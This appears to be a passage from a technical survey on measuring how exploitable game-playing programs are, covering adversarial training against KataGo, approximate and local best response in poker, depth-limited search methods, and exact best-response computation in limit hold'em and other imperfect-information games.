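The adversaries described so far learn about the victim only through play. Timbers and colleagues developed a method that also consults the victim's policy while planning. Approximate best response (ABR), whose search algorithm they call ISMCTS-BR, combines tree search with a neural network, much as AlphaZero does. It also handles hidden information, and it extends an earlier poker-specific method, local best response, to other games. Each simulation works as in AlphaZero's search, with two changes:

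1. It starts from a possible hidden state of the game, such as the victim's cards, which it samples from the exact probabilities given everything the adversary has observed.
2. At the victim's turns, it draws a move from the victim's actual policy.

The sampling probabilities come from Bayes' rule. If h is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and s is everything the adversary has observed, then

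Pr(h | s) = w(h) / (sum of w(h′) over all histories h′ consistent with s),

where w(h) is the probability of the deal multiplied by the probability that the victim would have made its moves in h. The adversary's own action probabilities cancel, since they are the same for every history it cannot tell apart. Suppose that a victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and that it bets every strong hand and a quarter of its weak ones. After a bet, the chance that it has a strong hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. An adversary that assumed 0.5 would call too often.

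Timbers and colleagues note that the usual version of tree search for hidden-information games does not sample from these probabilities, so it does not converge to a best response however long it runs.

Each simulation uses a particular set of hidden cards, but the algorithm keeps one set of statistics for all the states the adversary cannot distinguish. It therefore chooses moves using averages over the victim's possible hands.

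After each game, the program trains its network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it and q(a) is its share of the search's visits. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters θ.

Timbers and colleagues used about 132 of Google's specialised AI chips for each experiment, nearly all of them to generate games. In most of the small games where they could calculate the exact best response, ABR earned more than 95% of what that response earned. The method has to track the probability of every hidden state. This is easy in hold'em, where an opponent can hold at most 1,225 different hands, but impossible in games with vast numbers of hidden arrangements.

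Training a separate network for every victim is slow. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) presents a search that needs no new training when the victim changes. It looks a few moves ahead, then lets the adversary choose from a small set of prepared strategies for the rest of the game. It estimates each strategy's value by playing sample games against the victim's real policy, then finds the best move in one backward pass through the look-ahead tree.

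Milec and colleagues demonstrate the advantage in a tiny version of Battleship, in which each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two grid. The victim shoots at random but always leaves the top-left square until last, so an adversary that shoots first and hides its ship there wins every game. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the game is worth 0.25 to the first player, so the victim's exploitability is 0.75. An earlier search method modeled the victim as playing perfectly beyond the moves searched. When it searched one or two of the victim's moves ahead, it scored only 0.25, which gives a lower bound of zero. It had to search three moves ahead to find the weakness, while the new method needed to search only one.

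The search can miss a weakness that no strategy in the portfolio would exploit. As with checkpoints, the bound has to come from separate games against the victim, not from the values used to make the choice.

### Victim-play and adversarial tree search

Wang and colleagues independently developed a similar attack for Go, where there is no hidden state to sample. They changed KataGo's training process in two ways. In self-play, the program learns from both sides' moves. In their version, which they call victim-play, the adversary plays a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

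They also changed the tree search. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose whatever the searching program considers best for the opponent. A trap then looks worthless if there is a good reply to it, even if this particular victim would never find that reply. Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) replaces the assumption with a prediction of what the victim would really do. When it is the adversary's turn at position x, the search follows the move to position c with the highest value of

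V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined beyond c, p(c) is the network's probability for the move, N counts visits and α sets how much to explore. Ordinary search uses the same formula with the signs adjusted at the opponent's turns. A-MCTS instead takes the victim's predicted move there, and leaves positions with the victim to move out of V and N unless the game has ended.

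Wang and colleagues describe four ways of making the prediction.

| Variant | Prediction of the victim's move | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | A sample from the victim's network, without search | One evaluation of the victim's network per position |
| A-MCTS-S++ | The same, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does when it plays without search | Up to eight times as much for each prediction |
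| A-MCTS-R | A complete search by a simulated copy of the victim | Multiplied by the victim's number of visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | A copy of the victim's network, retrained to predict the moves it makes against the adversary | As for A-MCTS-S, plus the retraining |

The variant that uses the least compute underestimates a victim that searches, because it predicts the move the victim would make without searching. A-MCTS-R removes this error, but against KataGo at 4,096 visits, each of the adversary's moves would take thousands of times more compute.

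The choice between A-MCTS-S and A-MCTS-R can determine whether an adversary gives a positive bound. One of Wang and colleagues' adversaries had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used eight visits per move, it won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. If it played both colours equally often, the bound is zero with A-MCTS-S and about 0.38 with A-MCTS-R. Their later and stronger adversary gained nothing from A-MCTS-R at up to 128 victim visits, and A-MCTS-S++ did not help it either. They therefore used A-MCTS-S with 600 visits per move for their main results.

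The lower bound holds whether the adversary wins by exploiting a specific flaw or by being a better player overall. Wang and colleagues were looking for flaws, so they also tracked the computation that the adversary needed. Otherwise, a copy of KataGo trained for longer could have counted as a successful attack.

### Random starts and gradual difficulty

Wang and colleagues started their adversary from a random network, partly because they assumed an attacker without access to KataGo's weights and partly because they wanted the adversary to explore strategies unlike KataGo's own. Gleave and colleagues give a related reason for starting from scratch, which is that self-play can settle on a pair of policies that neither side can improve by small changes, even though a very different policy would win. An adversary that starts far from both policies is more likely to find that winning policy.

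The drawback is that a random network loses essentially every game to KataGo. The adversary could still learn a little from these losses, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board. The main solution was a curriculum in which the adversary plays victims of increasing strength.

KataGo's developers have released versions from throughout its training. The main adversary trained first against an early, weak version and moved on to the next whenever it was winning more than half its games. After eleven versions, all without search, it reached the strongest. The curriculum then increased that version's search in 17 stages, from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. During these stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

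The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Most of that computation went to the victim's search in the late stages of training. The adversary's own network was small, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed.

Testing saved versions of the adversary shows how much the bound depends on training time. The victim was KataGo at 4,096 visits, altered to pass only when passing was safe. Training time is in days on a single V100 graphics processor.

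| Training so far | Adversary's win rate | Win rate minus one half |
|---|---|---|
| 750 days | 64.6% | 0.146 |
| 1,206 days | 94% | 0.44 |
| 2,223 days | 95.7% | 0.457 |

A team limited to the first 750 days would have reported less than a third of the final figure for the same victim.

The early victims in a curriculum mainly help the adversary learn to play, since the final victim may not share their weaknesses. An attack that worked on the first version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions, and the finished adversary did not transfer well to the first. Timbers and colleagues used a simpler curriculum against AlphaZero, raising its search from 1 simulation per move to 800 in seven stages without changing the network. This significantly increased their estimate of AlphaZero's exploitability.

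Later attacks can start from an earlier adversary instead of a random network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) usually took Wang and colleagues' finished adversary and trained it further against a new victim. This takes less compute but tends to produce variations on the old attack. For more varied attacks, they started from an early checkpoint that could barely beat KataGo at one visit per move.

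Training any of these adversaries can stop at a strategy that small changes cannot improve, even though a better one exists. Tseng and colleagues trained one series of nine adversaries against successive victims. Three had relatively poor win rates against their own victims, but the ninth adversary beat all the victims in the series. The researchers concluded that the three adversaries' victims were probably no more robust than the last victim, and that the three adversaries had stopped at such strategies.

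### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

Attack methods differ in how much they require the attacker to know about the victim.

| Access | What the attacker can obtain | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The moves that the victim makes in play | Learning by trial and error, as in Gleave and colleagues' attack |
| Gray-box | The output of the victim's network for any position | Planning with the victim's own move probabilities, as in A-MCTS-S |
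| White-box | The weights and internal activations as well | Reading the victim's internal state, or retraining a copy of its network |

The victim's exploitability is the same in all three cases, but access affects how close a given amount of training gets to it. Timbers and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees only moves could partly make up for the limited access by querying the victim repeatedly to estimate its probabilities, or by training a second network to imitate it. Both methods take more computation and introduce error, which usually lowers the bound.

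In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much white-box access helps an adversary. They trained adversaries against 20 agents in a football simulator where each player controls a team of eleven. All the adversaries trained with PPO for 50 million steps. The black-box adversaries saw only the pitch. The others also saw either the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations of its last layer, or both. Adversaries with any of this extra information learned faster and performed better at the end of training. Those that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box ones did after 50 million.

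In principle, the black-box adversaries could have done as well as the white-box ones. Both sides see the pitch, and the victim's probabilities and activations follow from what it sees, so an adversary that had learned enough about the victim could work them out. Giving the adversary this information therefore does not invalidate the bound. In poker, reading the activations during play would invalidate it, because they depend on the victim's hidden cards and could reveal them. A white-box adversary in poker may still study the weights before the game and calculate how the victim would act with each possible hand.

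Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods favour defenders, because developers always have their own agent's weights and attackers often do not. Developers can also run as many test games as their computing budget allows, whereas an outsider may have to play through an interface that limits the number of games. An outsider's bound for the same agent will therefore usually be lower than what its developers could obtain.

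## Local best response in poker

Training an adversary against a strong victim can take months of processor time. Poker researchers already had a way to get a lower bound without training. Lisý and Bowling's local best response (LBR) is an opponent that knows the victim's policy, looks one action ahead and uses a rule of thumb for the rest of the hand. They built it to test no-limit hold'em programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ranked entrants by playing them against each other.

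A hand of hold'em has up to four rounds of betting. The two players bet after receiving two private cards each, then again after three shared cards are dealt, after a fourth and after a fifth. If neither has folded by the end, the better hand wins the pot.

The leading competition programs each solved a smaller version of this game in advance and stored the solution. The smaller version treated groups of similar hands as one hand (card abstraction) and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot (betting abstraction). If an opponent bet some other amount, the program translated it into one of the allowed sizes. These shortcuts were bound to weaken the programs' play, but before LBR nobody had a practical way to measure by how much.

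### How LBR chooses an action

LBR keeps a probability for each pair of private cards that the victim might hold. Poker players call this distribution a range. A deck contains 1,326 pairs, of which 1,225 remain once LBR rules out those that include its own cards. All of these start out equally likely. After each action a by the victim, LBR multiplies the probability of every hand h by

σ(s, h, a),

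the probability that the victim would take that action with that hand, given the shared cards and betting so far, s. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the range is exact if LBR can look up the victim's policy for every hand.

When it is LBR's turn, it gives each available action a score. Folding scores zero, so chips already in the pot count as gone. For anything else, LBR assumes that both players will check or call until the end of the hand, unless the victim folds immediately. Let P be the pot, c the amount that LBR must add to call, and w its chance of winning at the showdown, averaged over the victim's range and the shared cards still to come. Then

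U(call) = w·P − (1 − w)·c.

A bet of b chips on top of the call can also win the pot at once. If the victim would fold with probability f, and LBR would beat the hands that stay in with probability w′, then

U(bet b) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)].

LBR takes the action with the highest score, or folds if no score is above zero.

Suppose all the shared cards are out, the pot holds 100 chips, each player has 400 left and the victim has just checked. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that the victim has only three possible hands, a strong one that beats LBR's hand and two that lose to it.

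| Victim's hand | Probability before the check | Chance of checking with it | Probability after the check | Folds to a bet of 100 | Folds to a bet of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | never | never |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% of the time | always |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | always | always |

The products of the second and third columns are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives the fourth column. LBR now has three actions to compare:

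- Checking wins the pot with probability 0.8, so it scores 0.8 × 100 = 80.
- A bet of 100 makes the victim fold with probability 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.5. The hands that stay in are strong (0.2) and medium (0.3), so LBR beats them with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100) = 90.
- A bet of 400 makes the victim fold with probability 0.8, but only the strong hand calls. The score is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0.

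LBR therefore bets 100. The bet's score of 90 may be wrong because LBR ignores the possibility that the victim could raise with the strong hand. The bound is still valid because it comes from the chips LBR actually wins over many hands, not from the scores.

The slowest part of LBR is computing how the victim would respond to each bet with every hand it might hold. If LBR considers n bet sizes, playing a test hand can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as playing an ordinary one. The multiple falls to about n + 1 if the victim spends most of its time computing a policy for all its possible hands at once.

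### Results on the competition programs

Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier entries from the University of Alberta, both named Hyperborean. They also tested a program with no card abstraction, which had a separate policy for every hand but could choose from only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. They halved the stacks to 100 big blinds to make this program feasible.

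The table gives LBR's average winnings in milliblinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. Each figure comes from 100,000 hands, half in each seat. Where the table limits LBR to the last two rounds, LBR always checks or calls in the first two. The 56 bet sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus a bet of the whole stack.

| What LBR may do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card abstraction |
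|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |

In the 2016 competition, fewer than 24 milliblinds per hand separated any two of the top three programs. LBR's best result against Act1 was a win of 3,302 ± 122 milliblinds per hand, and it won more against the other three competition programs, so all four have an exploitability above 3,180 with 97.5% confidence. Each would therefore lose more than four times as much to its worst-case opponent as the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Choosing the best of several LBR settings favours lucky results, but the effect here is negligible because the next-best result against Act1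 was about 700 lower. Act1 had the lowest bound of the four, although Slumbot beat it in the competition.

When LBR used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean 2014's own abstraction, the program never had to translate a bet, yet LBR won 4,789, slightly more than with 56 sizes. The program's stored solution was also close to optimal for the simplified game, so Lisý and Bowling attribute its losses to its card abstraction.

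Removing card abstraction exposed the program to a different attack. It beat LBR comfortably when LBR used only the bet sizes in the program's betting abstraction, but lost 2,403 per hand when LBR used other sizes, and still lost 1,849 when LBR used only a few of them. Mapping each of these bets at random to one of the nearby sizes in the abstraction, instead of always to the closest, reduced the 2,403 loss only to 1,981 ± 224.

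### How loose the bound can be

The program without card abstraction also shows how badly LBR can underestimate a victim's exploitability. The program's simplified game was small enough for Lisý and Bowling to calculate a full best response using the same four actions, which won 90 milliblinds per hand. LBR lost 536 per hand when it used those actions in the last two rounds. That result alone would have revealed no weakness in the program, even though it can be beaten by at least 2,403 per hand.

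Part of the shortfall arises because LBR in that setting calls every bet in the first two rounds with any cards, which is expensive against an opponent that bets good hands. But LBR also lost 424 when it was free to fold in every round. It assumes that betting will stop, so it can underestimate the cost of a call when the victim may bet again and force it to pay more or fold.

Giving LBR more choices can also reduce its winnings. It won 5,062 from Hyperborean 2013 when it could use 56 bet sizes in only the last two rounds, but 619 when it could use them from the start. A true best response could never do worse with more options, since it could ignore the extra ones. LBR can do worse because it is greedy and chooses whichever action looks best now. It may therefore bet heavily before it has learned much about the victim's cards, or make the victim fold in a small pot that would have grown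 into a large one.

The player that always calls, whose exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand, isolates this effect. Against this player, LBR bets everything as soon as it is more likely than not to win. It won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the first round, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds.

Giving LBR too few actions can be just as harmful. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) ran LBR against a program that folds to every bet and otherwise checks. LBR won the full 750 when it could bet, but 250 when it could only fold or call, because without betting it could not make the program give up its big blind.

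Researchers run LBR with several settings and keep the highest lower bound on exploitability. Because they choose the settings by hand, a low bound may be due as much to the settings as to the victim's play.

### DeepStack and later programs

LBR's first notable failure was against DeepStack, a program introduced by Moravčík and colleagues. Each time DeepStack acts, it solves a small part of the game starting from the actual cards and bets, and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth beyond that part. It therefore doesn't store a complete strategy or need to translate unfamiliar bets. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professional players, it won an average of 492 milliblinds per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

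LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried:

| What LBR may do | LBR's result against DeepStack |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bet sizes in the second round | −602 ± 214 |

The last setting targeted the round in which DeepStack depends most on its neural network. Moravčík and colleagues write that the results do not prove DeepStack flawless, but suggest that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search than the one that defeated the older programs. This is a fair reading. The tests rule out large weaknesses of the kind LBR can find, including the translation errors that made the program without card abstraction lose so heavily. The lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability is still zero, and there is no useful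 upper bound.

Later programs beat LBR by more. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which learns by self-play and searches during play. ReBeL won 881 ± 94 from an LBR that could make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, reported that their program Supremus won 951 ± 96 and their reconstruction of DeepStack won 536 ± 68. They compare these results with those against an LBR that could only fold or call.

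These results do not support Zarick and colleagues' conclusion that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack. When LBR loses, its lower bound on exploitability is zero, however much it loses by, so a larger loss shows only that the program is better at beating that version of LBR. With pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds, LBR lost 383 to DeepStack and 536 to the program without card abstraction. By Zarick and colleagues' reasoning, the program without card abstraction would be less exploitable than DeepStack, yet LBR won 2,403 from it with other bet sizes.

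### Looking further ahead

LBR's main weakness is its assumption about future betting, which also applies only to poker. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) replaced this assumption in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. Their method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), searches a chosen number of actions ahead against the victim's real policy. Beyond that depth, it uses estimates of what each hand would be worth if both sides played perfectly. If the estimates are exact, CDBR earns at least the game value, so its bound cannot be negative.

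LBR has no such guarantee. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý tested both methods in Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy game, against policies produced by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm early. After 34 iterations, LBR could no longer win, and its losses grew with further iterations. CDBR's winnings never fell below zero.

They also ran both methods on a newer version of Slumbot in full no-limit hold'em. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 and LBR won 1,388 ± 150. Approximate best response, the learned method from Timbers and colleagues, had won 1,259 from the same version. Making LBR wait through the first two rounds no longer helped. All three figures are well above the 750 that Slumbot would lose by folding every hand, so the newer version would also do better against its worst-case opponent by always folding.

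Searching further ahead does not always make CDBR stronger. A deeper search may exploit an early mistake and so avoid a part of the game where the victim would have made a larger one. CDBR can also miss mistakes beyond its search depth, as in the earlier Battleship example. Even so, in 2025 Milec and colleagues treated CDBR and a more cautious variant as the state of the art for using limited look-ahead to exploit a known opponent.

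### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LBR itself. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained a no-limit hold'em agent by self-play for four days and tracked its progress with LBR, which they call a commonly used lower bound. As in 2016, their LBR checks and calls for two rounds, then chooses among folding, calling, betting the pot and betting all its chips.

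The final reported LBR value is −1,622.7 ± 158.9, but the text does not specify whose winnings these are. If they are LBR's, the bound is zero. If they are the agent's, its exploitability is at least 1,400 milliblinds per hand, about what LBR found for the newer Slumbot. The second reading is plausible because the agent's match results against Slumbot are given from the agent's side. In those matches, the agent won 13.5 ± 36.7 per hand over 900,000 hands, effectively a tie.

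Other researchers train a response instead. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for hold'em programs, offered both LBR and a best response trained by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* tested its Liar's Poker agent against trained responses, which still won about 0.25 units per round from the agent's more advanced checkpoints.

Recent tests of language models at poker mostly use neither method. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) matched language models against GTO Wizard AI, a strong program that approximates an equilibrium. The best model, a version of GPT-5.3, lost 160 milliblinds per hand. That loss is an estimate of a lower bound on the model's exploitability, but probably a very loose one, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent's habits. Provost and colleagues think the models are likely to be highly exploitable because they tend to play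 a given hand the same way each time, but leave measuring this to future work. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests a method for improving language models' play, also relies entirely on matches against GTO Wizard AI.

Cost is one obstacle to running LBR on these models. *PokerSkill* reports that GPT-5.5 costs about $0.30 per hand at its highest reasoning setting. LBR with two bet sizes could require up to 2,653 times as many decisions from the model, which would cost about $800 per hand. That would buy only one sampled action for each possible hand. LBR requires the probability of folding, so the researchers would have to repeat each query many times.

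## How close learned estimates come to the exact value

In a game small enough to compute an exact best response, researchers can measure how much of a victim's exploitability a learned opponent finds by dividing the opponent's winnings by those of the best response. Timbers and colleagues did this for approximate best response (ABR), their method that combines tree search with learning and uses the victim's policy during planning.

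### Tests in small games

The first version of Timbers and colleagues' paper, from 2020, covers Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. They tested ABR against a player that moves at random, using either a table, which stores a separate entry for every decision point, or a neural network, which has to generalise from the situations it was trained on. The figures are percentages of the exact best response's winnings.

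| Game | Random player, table | Random player, network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 99.6% | 86% | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | 97% | 94% | 97% |

In Leduc, the table version found almost everything, so most of the 14% that the network missed probably came from the network and its training. The paper's 2022 version supports this, with a figure of 98% for Leduc. In the same tests against a random player, Timbers and colleagues report 95% to 97% in three sizes of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard.

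Almost any sensible play beats a random player, so ABR was also tested against victims that respond to the state of the game. These victims came from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium over many iterations, stopped after ten iterations while its policy was still exploitable. ABR earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value in the seven Goofspiel and Scotland Yard games.

With more iterations, ABR's estimates stayed close to the exact values, but the percentages became erratic because the exploitability was approaching zero. A shortfall of 0.01 is 1% of an exploitability of 1 but 50% of an exploitability of 0.02. Strong agents have low exploitability, so a percentage measured on weak victims can make the method look more accurate than it would be on strong ones.

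Two victims with nearly the same exploitability can also take very different amounts of training to exploit. In Leduc, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and the policy from seven iterations of CFR+ has 1.01. ABR eventually found similar values for both, but took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy. Stopping training early would have produced a smaller lower bound for the CFR+ policy, even though it is slightly more exploitable.

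Learning is much slower than exact calculation in a game as small as Leduc. In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report 30 microseconds for the exact calculation and 150 seconds for the learned one, a ratio of five million. The 30 microseconds looks low, because a fast program that Rudolph and colleagues later released takes 0.03 seconds for a version of Liar's Dice with slightly fewer states, though much of that may be fixed overhead. Even at 0.03 seconds, the exact method would be 5,000 times faster. Learning is worthwhile only when the game is too large to enumerate, and then nobody can check the estimate against the exact value.

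### ABR and LBR in hold'em

Limit hold'em is the largest game in which Timbers and colleagues compared ABR with exact values. They also ran local best response (LBR), the poker opponent that looks one action ahead. The victims were very simple players, which poker researchers call chumps, and a player that acts at random.

| Victim | Exact NashConv (milliblinds per hand) | LBR | ABR, 2020 version | ABR, 2022 version |
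|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2,330 | 99% | 69% | 97% |
| Random | 8,800 | 65% | 99% | 90% |

The text of the 2020 version describes this as a test in no-limit hold'em, but the table's caption correctly refers to limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues had calculated that a player who always calls loses 1,163.48 milliblinds per hand in limit hold'em, averaged over the two seats. Doubling this gives a NashConv of 2,327, which matches the table. In no-limit hold'em, the same player loses about 50 big blinds per hand, so its NashConv would be about 100,000 milliblinds.

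Between the 2020 and 2022 versions, ABR's results rose by 28 points against one victim and fell by 9 against the other. The 2020 results suggested that ABR does badly against a player who always calls, but the 2022 figure shows that the problem was that particular implementation or training run. A single run of a learned opponent can fall well short of what the same general method can find.

LBR does well against the calling player because its rule of thumb assumes that both sides will check or call for the rest of the hand, which is what this victim does. Its lead over ABR is only 40 milliblinds, and LBR's standard error is up to 30, so the two are practically level. The assumption is badly wrong against a random player, which may fold if LBR bets later in the hand, because LBR ignores the value of those later bets.

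Timbers and colleagues found a similar pattern in no-limit hold'em, where they allowed ABR to fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. ABR won 49.7 big blinds per hand from the player who always calls, and LBR won 49.0. ABR won 47.9 from a player who calls half the time and raises the other half, while LBR won at most 24.4. The exact value for this second player is unknown, but the argument that gives 50 for the calling player also shows that it is at most 50, so ABR's winnings are at least 95% of that player's exploitability.

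Slumbot, the competition program, was a much stronger victim. ABR won 1,259 milliblinds per hand against it, far less than LBR's best result but more than LBR had won whenever it was not forced to check and call through the first two rounds. Timbers and colleagues present this as an advantage of a general method, which needs no such tuning.

The two methods faced slightly different versions of Slumbot. Its author supplied the data files for the 2016 program, but Timbers and colleagues ran them with newer code and a configuration that he thought was the best match. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý's search method later won 1,774 ± 137 from the newer program, so ABR found at most 71% of that program's exploitability, or 77% using the low end of the interval. This is well below the 95% or more that ABR usually reached in small games, and the true share may be even lower because 1,774 is only a lower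 bound.

### From weak victims to strong ones

The tests with exact values show that ABR works as intended and that its code has no gross errors. Timbers and colleagues say they relied on the simple players during development for this reason. The tests don't provide a correction factor for turning a lower bound in Go into an estimate of true exploitability.

One reason learned estimates can fall short of the exact value is the size of the game. A learner in Leduc can visit each of its 936 information sets many times, but an adversary in Go will only ever see a tiny fraction of the positions, and its training may never come near the winning strategy. Even against an opponent that played random legal moves in chess, ABR scored only 90% of the maximum, assuming that a best response would win every game. A casual player would be expected to beat such an opponent nearly every time.

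The victims are also too weak to establish how accurate ABR would be against stronger programs. In limit hold'em, ABR won 89% of what a best response wins against a player who always raises. A best response wins 3,698 milliblinds per hand against that player, so ABR fell about 400 short. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and for at least five of them it was less than 400 milliblinds per hand. ABR might well make smaller errors against such programs, but this result cannot establish that.

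The competition programs also played one another, so their results provide a different calibration. Rockhopper ranked first, and the amount it won from each opponent is a lower bound on that opponent's exploitability. The table compares these winnings with Johanson and colleagues' exact exploitability values, in milliblinds per hand.

| Victim | Rockhopper's winnings | Exact exploitability | Share found |
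|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3 ± 2 | 135 | 2% |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 1 ± 4 | 141 | 1% |
| GGValuta | 7 ± 2 | 237 | 3% |
| GS6.IRO | 37 ± 6 | 318 | 12% |
| PULPO | 9 ± 2 | 399 | 2% |
| Littlerock | 77 ± 5 | 422 | 18% |

Rockhopper, a strong opponent that had not trained against these victims, won between 1% and 18% of what their exploitability would allow. Its results also ranked them incorrectly, since PULPO lost much less to it than GS6.IRO did but was more exploitable. An opponent trained against each victim should win far more. These programs would be good subjects for a test of ABR because they are strong agents whose exact exploitability is known, but Timbers and colleagues tested it only on simple players in this game.

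For Go, the gap between the learned estimate and the exact value is therefore unknown, except where an adversary wins nearly every game, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Exact computation in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues had to examine the whole of limit hold'em to obtain those exact values. They walked the tree of public events, merged equivalent suits, and found a faster way to compare hands at the end of the game. With five shared cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards, and comparing every pair with every other takes over a million steps. Johanson and colleagues instead sorted the hands by strength and went through the list once, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker or stronger hand.

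Two players can't hold the same card, so for each of its own hands, the program subtracts the probability of all opposing hands that contain either card in that hand. This subtracts the hand made up of both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is identical to that of the full comparison but takes 7.7 times less time to compute.

They then split the calculation into 24,570 parts, each taking about four and a half minutes. They evaluated more than three dozen policies, using ten years of processor time in total.

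Exact values also revealed an effect that matches had not shown. As the algorithm that solved a program's simplified game ran longer, the policy's exploitability in that game kept falling, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

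### The sequence form

Exploitability is unusually easy to calculate exactly in limit hold'em, because all the betting is public and a player has at most 1,326 possible hands. In games with hidden moves, the number of possible hidden states grows as play goes on. Rudolph and colleagues produced fast exact calculations for four such games (the ordinary and abrupt versions of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe) and for Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player.

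Their program writes policies in the sequence form, a compact representation that dates from the 1960s. A sequence is a series of one player's moves, together with what that player observed along the way. Its weight is the product of the probabilities the player gives to those moves. If a player bets with probability 0.5 and calls a raise with probability 0.4, the sequence "bet" has weight 0.5 and "bet, then call" has weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

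Let x list the weights of all the first player's sequences and y those of the second player's. The first player's expected payoff is then

xᵀAy = Σ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff when the two players have followed sequences i and j to the end of the game, multiplied by the probability of any chance events involved. To find the first player's best response to a victim, the program does three things:

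1. It converts the victim's policy into the list of weights y.
2. It calculates g = Ay. Each entry of g is the total payoff from the endings where the responding player has followed a particular sequence, weighted by how likely chance and the victim are to allow them.
3. It works backwards through the responding player's information sets, keeping the highest total at each, as the conventional calculation does.

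The program repeats the calculation for the other seat and averages the two results to get the exploitability. Storing sequences takes roughly a thousandth of the memory the full game tree would need. The matrix A would still be too large to store, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. In the three-by-three games, it divides this work among processor threads according to the 81 possible pairs of first two moves.

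The times below are for one best-response calculation on a 24-core processor.

| Game | Game states | Information sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt rules | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
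| Dark Hex, abrupt rules | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

OpenSpiel, the standard library, ran out of memory on all five games. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and the new program took 0.45 seconds. In the papers on learning algorithms that Rudolph and colleagues reviewed, the largest game with an exact exploitability figure had 24,576 information sets, about a thousandth as many as the largest of the five games.

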